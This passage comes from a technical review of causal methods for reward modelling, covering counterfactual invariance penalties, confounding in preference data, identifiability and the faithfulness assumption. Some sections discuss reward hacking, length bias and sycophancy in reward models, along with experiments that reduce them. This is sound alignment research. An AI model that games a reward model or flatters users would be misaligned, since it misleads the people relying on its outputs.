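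Veitch and colleagues enforce a signature by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1, and the conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label.

### Why passing the test is not enough

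Counterfactual invariance is a property of single examples, but a signature describes distributions. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how large this difference is using only two binary variables, Z and a prediction that Z may affect. Each example must belong to one of four types: the prediction is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z.

Suppose the prediction is 1 half the time at both values of Z. The predictor could be perfectly invariant, with half of the examples always getting 0 and the other half always getting 1. It is also possible that changing Z would flip every prediction, because the prediction copies Z for half of the examples and reverses it for the rest. These two populations, and any mixture of them, produce exactly the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independences puts any lower limit on how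 often a binary prediction stays the same when Z changes.

Changing Z can flip fewer predictions when one answer is rare at both values of Z. By the same formulas, if the prediction is 0 in 90% of cases at each value, changing Z can flip at most 20% of predictions. This limit is less helpful for a reward model, whose scores are usually spread out.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. Researchers defend faithfulness with the same kind of argument, but here it counts against inferring invariance from independence. They also show that in almost all discrete models, an invariant function can use only variables that are not downstream of Z. If every variable is downstream, the function must be constant. "Almost all" assumes that the model is drawn at random, which poorly describes a network trained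 to satisfy an independence.

Veitch and colleagues also warn that a signature can hold when the predictor is not invariant. The predictor's output f(X) may be independent of Z even though Z affects it, if the training data lack some values of Z or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text. They describe the signature as the closest substitute for invariance that observational data allow.

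### What carries over to new data

Theorem 4.2 concerns predictors that are actually invariant. It compares a training domain with a new domain that has the same graph and the same overall frequency of each label. The domains may differ only in the hidden common cause or the selection rule, as when books are rare in training and common in use. Under certain conditions, among all invariant predictors, the one with the lowest expected error in training also has the lowest error in the new domain.

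If the label causes the text, no further condition is needed. If the text causes the label and selection is the only outside link, the association must be purely spurious. With a hidden common cause U and no selection, the association must be purely spurious and the effects must also add up:

Y = g(unaffected part) + h(U) + noise

The best prediction from the unaffected part is then g plus the average of h(U). That average is the same in both domains because neither the mean of Y nor the distribution of the unaffected part has changed. Without additivity, the best prediction can differ between domains. For example, if detail makes reviews more helpful to camera buyers but less helpful to novel buyers, a shift from cameras to novels would reverse the effect of detail, and a predictor trained mostly on cameras would give that effect the wrong sign.

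The theorem also does not establish whether an invariant predictor is the best one to use. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text has a single feature, present only when Y and Z are both 1. Whenever the feature is present, Y is 1 in every domain, yet an invariant predictor has to ignore it because it depends on Z. They show that invariance gives the best worst-case performance across compatible domains if the theorem's conditions hold, the data have overlap, and the shared part adds no information about Y once Z and the unaffected part are known.

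Some robustness follows from the signature alone. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives this for the conditional signature. If predictions are independent of Z given Y, the model's accuracy on each label is the same at every value of Z. In anti-causal data, changing the association between Z and Y therefore leaves overall accuracy unchanged, provided the label frequencies stay the same. The population in which every prediction flips with Z would pass this test too. A developer who requires only stable accuracy under such shifts does not need counterfactual invariance.

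### Penalties that match the graph and penalties that don't

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to classification tasks. One experiment used Amazon clothing reviews. For each review, they set Z by coin flip and used it to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". The label was whether the rating was high. They then resampled the reviews so that label and suffix agreed only 30% of the time. Since they had created the suffixes, they could swap them and observe the true counterfactual.

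Reviewers write to explain their ratings, so these data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty matches them. With that penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A heavy marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

Another experiment used natural text, with sentiment as Z. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and the stress test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The conditional penalty made the model less sensitive to these swaps, while the marginal penalty made it more sensitive.

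Veitch and colleagues call this effect strange and don't explain it, but their sampling may explain it. They sampled the data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the tag. A model that recognised clothing perfectly and ignored sentiment would therefore predict the tag at very different rates in the two groups, and the marginal penalty would penalise that difference. To remove the difference and still recognise clothing, a model would have to use sentiment to raise its scores for positive reviews.

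The penalty that matched the graph also helped under domain shift. On the helpfulness task, an ordinary model trained at the 30% setting did worse than chance when the association reached 80% in the opposite direction. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate in the training domain but lost less accuracy in other domains. On MNLI, a dataset in which negation words often accompany the label "contradiction", the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group where it was lowest, while the marginal penalty did not improve it.

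A matching penalty can still do little if it measures dependence poorly. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) ran their own version of the MNLI test with a smaller model. Conditional MMD raised worst-group accuracy only from 61.6% to 62.7%. Their penalty, which measures the same conditional independence with a different statistic, raised it to 76.0%.

In these experiments the researchers had built the associations or knew how the labels were produced. Elsewhere the graph has to come from knowledge of the subject. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) prove that three families of graph fit the assumption that domains differ only in a hidden common cause of Z and the label Y. In anti-causal data, the distribution of the part of the input unaffected by Z, given the label, stays constant across domains. If the input causes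 the label and the common cause affects only Z and the label, the overall distribution of the unaffected part stays constant. The third family covers data such as medical tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease, and there the distribution of the label given the unaffected part stays constant. A method that enforces one of these constancies can discard useful information in data where another holds. Wang and Veitch also note that no popular method consistently beats ordinary training on benchmarks of real domain shifts.

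### The same penalties in reward models

A team from Meta and the University of Chicago applied the idea to alignment in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. X is the prompt and response together, Y is the rater's preference, and Z is a factor such as length. Their graph also has an arrow directly from Z to the preference label, to represent biased raters. They derive from the graph that an invariant reward must be independent of Z, and call this "merely a necessary condition". They hope this condition narrows the range of models enough to steer training toward an invariant one.

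For length, the team sorted responses into bins, computed the MMD between the reward distributions of every pair of bins, and added the total to the training loss. Besides this "unconditional" version, there is a conditional one that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses because, the team argues, developers mainly care about generating the kind of response that raters choose.

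The team's graph supports only the unconditional version. Raters read the responses before choosing, so the label is a collider between quality and length. If raters prefer both higher quality and greater length, a short response that won probably won on quality. A reward model that ignored length would so tend to score short chosen responses higher than long ones, and the conditional penalty would treat this difference as a bias.

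The experiments covered four biases and, for each one, used a reward model to train a version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model. The results for length bias appear only as plots. The table gives examples from the other three biases, and lower magnitudes are better throughout.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: prompts on which all 50 sampled answers contained a set phrase | 92.67% | 19.78% | 62.64% |
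| Concept bias: "price" in Yelp reviews | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Concept bias: "comedy" in IMDB reviews | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
| Discrimination: average effect of gender, race and age | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The sycophancy result looks like evidence against the argument from the collider, because the conditional version won easily. But the team had created the association by putting "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected response 20% of the time. In these data the label causes Z, which is not what their graph shows. A reward model that gave correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on the rest. The unconditional penalty punishes this ideal model and the conditional penalty does not, so the winner is the penalty that fits the way the team built the data. (The user's suggested answer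 in these prompts was always correct, so the test measures attachment to a phrase more than willingness to endorse an error.)

For concept bias, the team filtered reviews so that positive ones always mentioned one concept, such as food. The conditional version was less biased than the unconditional version for eight of the nine concepts. But its accuracy on the IMDB film reviews that mentioned the concept was about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional version. The review is part of the prompt, which the chosen and rejected responses share, so the concept is unrelated to the preference label. In that situation, a model that meets the conditional requirement also meets the unconditional one, but not the other way round. The stricter requirement may have removed information the model needed.

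The discrimination test used real preference data, in which raters had read the responses before choosing. The unconditional version did best overall on this test. The conditional version raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264 in scenarios that only implied gender.

In the length experiments, both versions beat the starting model more often than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did. As the weight on the MMD penalty grew, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. The team interprets this as a reduction in length bias, but it could also mean that the model has begun to penalise length.

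### Why length fits the theorem badly

Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the part of the text unaffected by Z must be independent of Z in the data. If the two share a common cause, the method discards more information than necessary.

The prompt is a common cause of a response's length and content. "Explain how a bill becomes law" calls for a longer answer than "What is the capital of Peru?", and for different content. The prompt is also part of X in the reward model's graph, and since a response's length does not influence the prompt that came before it, the prompt belongs to the part of X that length does not affect. The requirement therefore fails whenever some prompts receive longer responses than others.

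Differences between prompts may do little harm. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the training objective. Such constants can even out a reward model's average scores for short and long answers without changing which response to a given prompt scores higher.

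It cannot do this when quality and length are correlated among responses to the same prompt, as in the earlier thoroughness example. The ideal reward model in that example ignores length, but because thorough responses tend to be longer, it fails the unconditional test and the ODIN term penalises it.

The equation for the two conflicting signatures applies here with thoroughness in place of Y. A score that depends only on thoroughness must have the same distribution for thorough and careless responses to be independent of length. A model that passes the independence test and still scores thorough responses higher must therefore score equally thorough responses differently according to their length. In data like these, independence from length is not even a necessary condition for invariance, and a developer who enforces independence must give up either the model's usefulness or invariance.

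An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that suppressing length has harmful side effects in practice. The researchers trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and without the penalty neither confidence nor accuracy changed. A fixed per-token penalty is cruder than an MMD penalty, so the result shows a risk that both share but does not measure that risk for MMD.

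Fawkes and Evans give the correct necessary condition for such cases. An invariant prediction must be independent of Z once we fix a valid adjustment set. These variables block every non-causal path between Z and the prediction, and none of them lies on a causal path. If Z is length, the reward should be unrelated to length among equally thorough responses to similar prompts. This is hard to test because preference datasets do not record thoroughness.

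The counterfactual is also hard to construct. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that grade single steps of a mathematical solution, defines the ideal comparison as a step with all its content removed and its length unchanged. No such step exists, so the method approximates it by adding noise, which may leave some of the content intact.

These problems affect how to read reports of success. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports, as evidence of invariance, that average reward hardly varies with length among chosen answers to mathematics problems (standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins). A flat average is a weaker condition than the signature, because the spread of scores could still differ between bins. If longer answers to these problems tend to be better, a flat average would mean that the model penalises length.

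### When independence is sufficient

Kavak and colleagues recently proved that an independence condition is sufficient for causal stability, a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. Causal stability means that the label affects the prediction only through routes the developer approves of. The proof applies to anti-causal data in which the researchers have recorded every biasing variable and those variables have overlap within each label. Under these conditions, a model is causally stable if its predictions are independent of the biasing variables given the label.

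They tested the theorem on synthetic images, where they could generate true counterfactuals. The task was to classify a shape as large or small when its horizontal and vertical positions were both misleading clues. When both positions were recorded, training almost eliminated the model's sensitivity to them. When only one was recorded, sensitivity to both fell but did not disappear.

Causal stability averages over cases, so a predictor could satisfy it even if changing a biasing variable altered individual predictions, as long as the changes cancelled out within each label. Kavak and colleagues accept this, arguing that invariance for every example depends on outcomes nobody observes and is often impractical to enforce.

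Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study a model that predicts students' grades. They prove that their version of counterfactual fairness holds exactly when, among students of equal ability, predictions have the same distribution in every group. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group and can be computed exactly from a student's features and group. They also redraw chance events, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, when they consider the same student in another group. The result therefore constrains the distribution of predictions for students of a given ability, but the prediction for any one student may still change with group.

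Demir and colleagues write the counterfactuals themselves instead of inferring invariance from a graph. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. Where it doesn't, they train the language model so that its responses to both prompts receive the same average reward. Because the reward model's scores may also depend on the group named in a prompt, in one version of the method they change the names and pronouns in the responses and score both sets under the same prompt.

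With matched pairs, no hidden common cause can create the difference between the two prompts. But equal average reward is again only a necessary condition, since two pieces of advice can earn the same reward and differ in substance. The method also requires that race or gender can be changed by replacing a few words, and length can't be changed that cleanly.

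## The case for settling identifiability first

The borrowed responses in *RRM* and the penalties that enforce signatures both change training. Some researchers think that, before choosing a training method, a developer should name the quantity a claim is about and show that the available kind of data would determine it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) takes this view, putting identifiability ahead of estimation. In one of its examples, a developer measures the effect of a design change using only an automated judge that scores long responses higher. Judging more responses gives a more precise estimate of the change's effect on the judge's scores, but its effect on users remains unknown.

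*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this view to reward models. It lists assumptions under which preference data have a causal interpretation, compares them with how developers usually collect such data, and reports two experiments on what happens when the assumptions fail or nearly fail.

### Potential outcomes for preference labels

In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers observe only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a preference comparison the same way. The treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Each rater has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses they could have seen, but the dataset contains only the outcomes for those they did see.

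The quantity of interest is E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of all raters who would prefer y to y′ if everyone judged that pair. An ordinary reward model fits E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], the share who preferred y among the raters who judged the pair. The two shares can differ, as the two averages did in the job-training example.

Reward models usually add the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which each response has a score r and

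P(rater prefers y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Preference data can at best determine the difference between two scores, because a constant added to both cancels out. Even that assumes that scores exist. Frauen and colleagues point out that preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no single score can represent such preferences.

### The assumptions behind Proposition 1

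Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start with three standard assumptions from causal inference.

*Consistency* means that the recorded label is the rater's potential outcome for the texts they saw. This requires L(x; y, y′) to have a definite value, which it may not have if the label also depends on when or under what conditions the rater judged the texts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions plausibly affect their labels in this way.

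Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, have drifted over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024, and it also rose within individual voters. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A "both are bad" verdict therefore needs a date. The choice between two responses seems more stable, so the drift probably matters less for reward models, which mostly learn from that choice.

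*Unconfoundedness* means that the texts a rater judges are unrelated to how that rater would judge any given texts. It depends on which raters judge which texts, so it can fail even if the texts themselves are ordinary.

*Positivity* is the overlap requirement, here applied to every combination of prompt and responses.

Under these assumptions, Proposition 1 states that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

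Positivity ensures that some raters judge the pair of responses, and unconfoundedness ensures that they are representative of all raters, so their average potential outcome equals the population's. Consistency means that their potential outcomes are the labels in the dataset, so the population average is identifiable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the two responses is also identifiable.

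### Raters who write their own prompts

Developers often collect preferences opportunistically, when a user types a question, sees two responses and picks one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more niche questions than other users and also like detailed answers full of jargon. Expertise affects both the prompt and the preference, so it is a hidden common cause if nobody records it.

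Suppose that half of all users are experts, and that they write 90% of the niche prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. On both kinds of prompt, experts prefer the more technical response 80% of the time and other users prefer it 30% of the time. The technical response then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of comparisons on niche prompts and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% on everyday prompts. If the developer had assigned prompts to raters at random, the technical response would have won 55% of comparisons on both. A reward model trained on the original data would learn to favor technical responses on niche prompts, although no rater's preference depends on the kind of prompt.

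Whether 75% is wrong depends on what the developer wanted to know. If the same mix of people keep asking the same questions, 75% correctly predicts how often someone who asks a niche question will prefer the technical response. It is badly wrong for a newly diagnosed patient who asks a niche question, because that patient has only a 30% chance of preferring the technical response. It is also wrong as an estimate of what all users would choose. Whether confounding is a defect therefore depends on the quantity being estimated, which is a good reason to state that quantity explicitly.

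Both ingredients of this kind of confounding appear in real data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write prompts and rate the responses. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and US participants asked about abortion more often than people from other regions. Of the coefficients relating identity to topic, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. People also disagreed about responses to essentially the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?" But the link between identity and prompt was far from total, since in 84% of the small groups of similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as diverse as a random sample would have been.

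If the developer has recorded the relevant trait, they can fix the problem by estimating preferences separately for each value of it. Unconfoundedness and positivity then have to hold within each group, so experts must judge some everyday prompts and other users must judge some niche ones.

### From whole texts to their features

Positivity is unachievable in practice for whole texts. A language model that samples at random gives almost any response some tiny probability, so the assumption can hold in theory. But a prompt and pair of responses that appear in a dataset usually appear only once, often with a single person's judgement, and most possible pairs never appear.

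Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with latent features. Some describe only the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and others describe the response, such as its factual accuracy, style or length. *Latent sufficiency* is the assumption that two texts with the same features earn the same reward from a given rater. It resembles the sufficiency assumption in *RRM*, but *RRM* treats whatever does not depend on the prompt as an artifact to remove. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's approach, length is a feature that raters may or may not care about.

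The prompt's features matter because they can change what makes a response good. For instance, a summary should usually be more concise than creative writing. If the prompt only added the same constant to both scores, the model would not need to include the prompt.

*Latent positivity* then requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing, which is much weaker than requiring every text to. Write z for the features of the prompt and w and w′ for those of the two responses. Given consistency, unconfoundedness and the two latent assumptions, Proposition 2 states that

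E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z, w, w′]

Averaging the labels of past comparisons with the same features is enough to predict preferences between two unseen responses. This result is attractive because a reward model's job is to predict preferences for new text. But it assumes the features are known, and learning them from data is a harder problem with its own identifiability conditions.

Even with the right features, the data may lack some combinations of them. For example, complete answers are rarely succinct, and questions about work rarely get informal replies. If two features always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects, which is the problem in Proposition 3.1 of *RRM*.

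### When two features nearly coincide

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a milder version of this problem on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of responses. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs each, varying how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. The reward models, small networks on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B, were trained only on the texts and the labels.

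One test set had the same correlation as the training set. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column of the table gives the share of these conflicting pairs in a training set if the differences were normally distributed. This share follows from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation ρ in training | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
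|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy barely moved, so a developer who relied on it would have noticed almost nothing. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs fell by 6.7 points. These pairs are harder anyway (64.5% in the first row), because neither response is better on both features and the model has to weigh one against the other. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without any manipulation.

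The two weights were still identifiable, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. The correlation never reached 1, so every training set contained some conflicting pairs, and unlimited data would have determined both weights. The experiment shows that a quantity can be identifiable and still be hard to learn from 15,000 examples. Unlike in the earlier length example, more data of the same kind should eventually help.

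### When the prompt gives away the rater's objective

The other experiment includes a case with no overlap. It uses HH-RLHF, a preference dataset with two parts. In one, raters judged the helpfulness of responses, mostly to requests for assistance. In the other, they judged the harmlessness of responses, mostly to attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. The rater's objective and the type of prompt therefore coincide perfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations in 2024, so every pair of responses had a label for each objective.

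Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extended version to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with a fixed share of consistent comparisons, in which the prompt type matched the objective. At 50%, the prompt type doesn't predict the objective, while at 100% the training set has the same structure as the original data.

They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the objective as an input:

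- The *base* model joins the objective to a numerical representation of the text and passes both through one network.
- The *multihead* model first computes features from the text alone, then feeds them to one of two output networks, depending on the objective.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from those features. Training rewards the features for defeating this guess, which should remove information about the prompt type that is irrelevant to the reward.

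The table shows accuracy on inconsistent cases, such as a helpfulness judgement of responses to a harmful prompt.

| Consistent share of training data | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

In the last row, all three models scored just below 55%, and the most elaborate one did worst. The training data contained no helpfulness judgements of harmful prompts, so any prediction about them fitted the data equally well. Accuracy on consistent cases ranged from 64.1% to 68.4%, and the adversarial model scored highest. A developer with only the original kind of data would therefore have picked that model, with no warning that its accuracy could fall below 55%.

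With some overlap, the architecture made a difference. At 80% consistency, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points, its largest lead in the experiment. Part of this gain must come from something other than removing confounding, because the adversarial model also led slightly at 50%, where the objective is unrelated to the prompt type and there is no association for its extra network to detect. Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the architecture, as replacing a fifth of the fully consistent training set with inconsistent examples raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 7.8 points.

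Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present this as a study of confounding, but the models were given each rater's objective. Once a model takes the objective into account, the objective no longer confounds the comparison, and the failure in the last row is due to missing overlap. Real preference datasets seldom record what a rater was trying to achieve. Without that information, a developer could not build the two output networks or count the inconsistent cases, and a model would average over the objectives of whoever wrote each type of prompt, as in the example with the experts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that unobserved objectives are the more realistic problem, but their experiment does not measure how much worse that problem is.

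### Sufficient conditions and weaker substitutes

The assumptions in Propositions 1 and 2 are sufficient for identifiability but not necessary. If a developer shows that one of them fails, the propositions no longer support a causal conclusion, but another argument may. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention data from several environments, such as different platforms or groups of users, as the most likely substitute.

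*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* contains a theorem of this kind. It assumes that the environments differ only in the spurious features, and that the features relevant to the reward have the same relationship to the reward in every environment. Under these and some further conditions, the relevant features are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, meaning a re-encoding that loses no information.

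This replaces one set of assumptions with another. A medical website and a general chatbot would be two environments with different prompts, but their users would also differ in how they judge technical answers, and the theorem does not allow that. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) is enthusiastic about learning from multiple environments but lists finding meaningful ones for language models as an open problem.

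A more practical objection is that demanding full identification would block useful methods. At 80% consistency, the adversarial model improved accuracy on the hard cases although nobody had shown that it recovered the true features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, answer a similar objection about methods for studying the inside of models. They argue that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. The 68.4% accuracy on consistent cases did not rule those out. But they also accept that different tasks need different degrees of identification, which seems right for reward models too. Predicting choices between responses like those in the dataset needs no causal identification, but steering a language model with the reward does, because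 RLHF can break correlations between features that held in the dataset.

Data that do not identify a quantity can still limit its possible values. In the earlier length example, the data could not show whether responses padded at random would win 60%, 50% or 45% of the time, but they do rule out some rates. Half of all responses were already the longer one in their pair, and they won 60% of the time. Nobody saw the other half padded, so their win rate with padding could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate must therefore lie between 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 80%. If we assume that padding never turns a win into a loss, the lower limit rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%, because the shorter responses already won 40% of the time without padding. For preference data that violate the standard assumptions, Frauen and colleagues recommend this approach, called partial identification,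 along with sensitivity analysis.

### Collecting different data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect more from changes to data collection than from new architectures. Their ideal is an experiment that randomly assigns prompts and responses to a representative population of raters. In the example with the experts, this would give the correct population average of 55%. But that average combines 80% for one group with 30% for the other and describes neither, so the developer would still need to record who the raters are.

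Existing platforms randomise only part of the treatment. Chatbot Arena picks the models at random, but visitors write the prompts. The random choice of models still let Chen and colleagues check whether voters became harsher just after seeing a strong model. They found that voters did not. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar platform run by the French government, warns that its volunteers tend to be already interested in AI. They may also write short prompts to test the models instead of asking what they want to know.

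Random assignment does not create combinations that language models rarely produce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose targeted interventions for those, such as generating two responses that differ in a single feature. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this kind of effort helps. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about the values that a response should express. But when they sampled four responses to an everyday prompt from one model, on average 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. If no such response appears, nobody can choose it, so the data cannot show that anyone prefers it. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

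Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using an automated judge to pick the preferred responses. Models trained on ordinary responses beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models trained on deliberately varied responses from a single model won around 70–90% of the time. Since the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows the effect of the candidate responses, not how well the models learned human preferences. Zhang and colleagues later collected a dataset that includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. Researchers can use these prompts to compare how different people judge the same responses, which is impossible when each prompt has one rater.

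Another proposal is to ask raters for their reasons. In experiments with simulated robots, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, while a method that used stated reasons kept improving. Reasons are expensive to collect, and they help only with influences that raters are aware of, so a rater who unconsciously associates length with quality will not mention it.

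Randomisation can also change which effect a study measures. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a type of conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but researchers are often interested in something about the conversation itself. A similar trade-off arises with preference data. If a developer assigns niche medical prompts at random, many judgements will come from people who would never have asked those questions and may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

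## Whether faithfulness can be assumed

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity in their propositions, but not faithfulness. They estimate how raters respond to given texts and never infer that an arrow is missing. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues do infer from independences in the training data that there is no arrow between artifacts and the label. That inference is valid only if the independences could not have arisen with the arrow present.

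### Two influences that cancel

In a concrete version of the three-variable example from Uhler and colleagues, X₁ is the length of a response, X₂ is its number of headings and X₃ is its score from a reward model. Each variable is measured from its average and has its own normally distributed noise with variance one. Suppose each unit of length adds a₁₂ = 0.5 headings, each heading adds a₂₃ = 0.6 to the score, and the direct effect of length on the score is a₁₃ = −0.3. An extra unit of length then raises the score by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through headings and lowers it by 0.3 directly. The covariance of length and score is therefore 0, and because the variables are jointly normal, length and score are independent.

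A researcher who assumed faithfulness would get more than one arrow wrong. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding graphs from data, starts with a line between every two variables and deletes a line if it finds the two independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed. Here it would delete the line between length and score. But length and score are dependent among responses with the same number of headings, which indicates a collider at headings. The algorithm would therefore return length → headings ← score, with the second arrow backwards, and more data would only make this wrong graph look more certain. According to the graph, adding headings has no effect on the score, although each heading actually adds 0.6.

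The standard defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. If each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible weights fill a cube, and those for which a₁₃ equals −a₁₂a₂₃ form a surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so a point drawn at random from the cube has probability zero of landing on it. Larger graphs have more such surfaces, but their total volume is still zero. The assumption is also familiar from ordinary statistics. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) points out that researchers who drop variables with small regression coefficients from a causal study are already treating independence as a sign of no effect.

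The same measure-zero result holds for discrete data such as preference labels, but in discrete data an influence can also disappear when different groups are pooled. Suppose half of all prompts ask for an explanation and half for a quick fact. The longer response wins 70% of comparisons on explanations and 30% on quick facts, so overall it wins exactly half. Length matters for both kinds of prompt but is unrelated to winning in the dataset as a whole. Klimova, Uhler and Rudas (2014), in *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions*, give a numerical example in which any two of three variables are independent but the three together are not. This cannot happen with jointly normal variables. A researcher who analysed the two kinds of prompt separately would find the effect, but would first have to think of separating them.

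### How much data would be enough

Exact cancellation may have probability zero, but near-cancellation doesn't, and a finite dataset often cannot distinguish the two. Robins and colleagues illustrate the problem with the number of cigarettes a person smokes, X, a later measure of disease, Y, and an unmeasured common cause of both, Z:

- X = aZ + noise
- Y = bX + cZ + noise

All three variables have variance one, so the correlation of X and Y is b + ac. With a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, the correlation is zero. Intervening to raise X by one unit would still raise Y by 0.72, whereas in the headings example the total effect of length on the score was zero.

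The table shows what happens when c moves slightly away from −0.8. The last column gives the sample size at which the correlation reaches twice its standard error, taking the standard error as 1/√n.

| c | Correlation of X and Y | Effect of X on Y | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | 0.009 | 0.72 | about 49,000 |
| −0.799 | 0.0009 | 0.72 | about 4.9 million |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | no sample is large enough |

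The first two rows satisfy faithfulness, but an analyst with 10,000 records would probably still find no correlation in either and conclude that X does not affect Y.

A statistical test is pointwise consistent if its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true weights are. It is uniformly consistent if, for any chosen error level, a single sample size keeps the chance of error below that level for all possible weights, at least when the effect is larger than some stated amount. Only uniform consistency lets an analyst say in advance how much data is enough.

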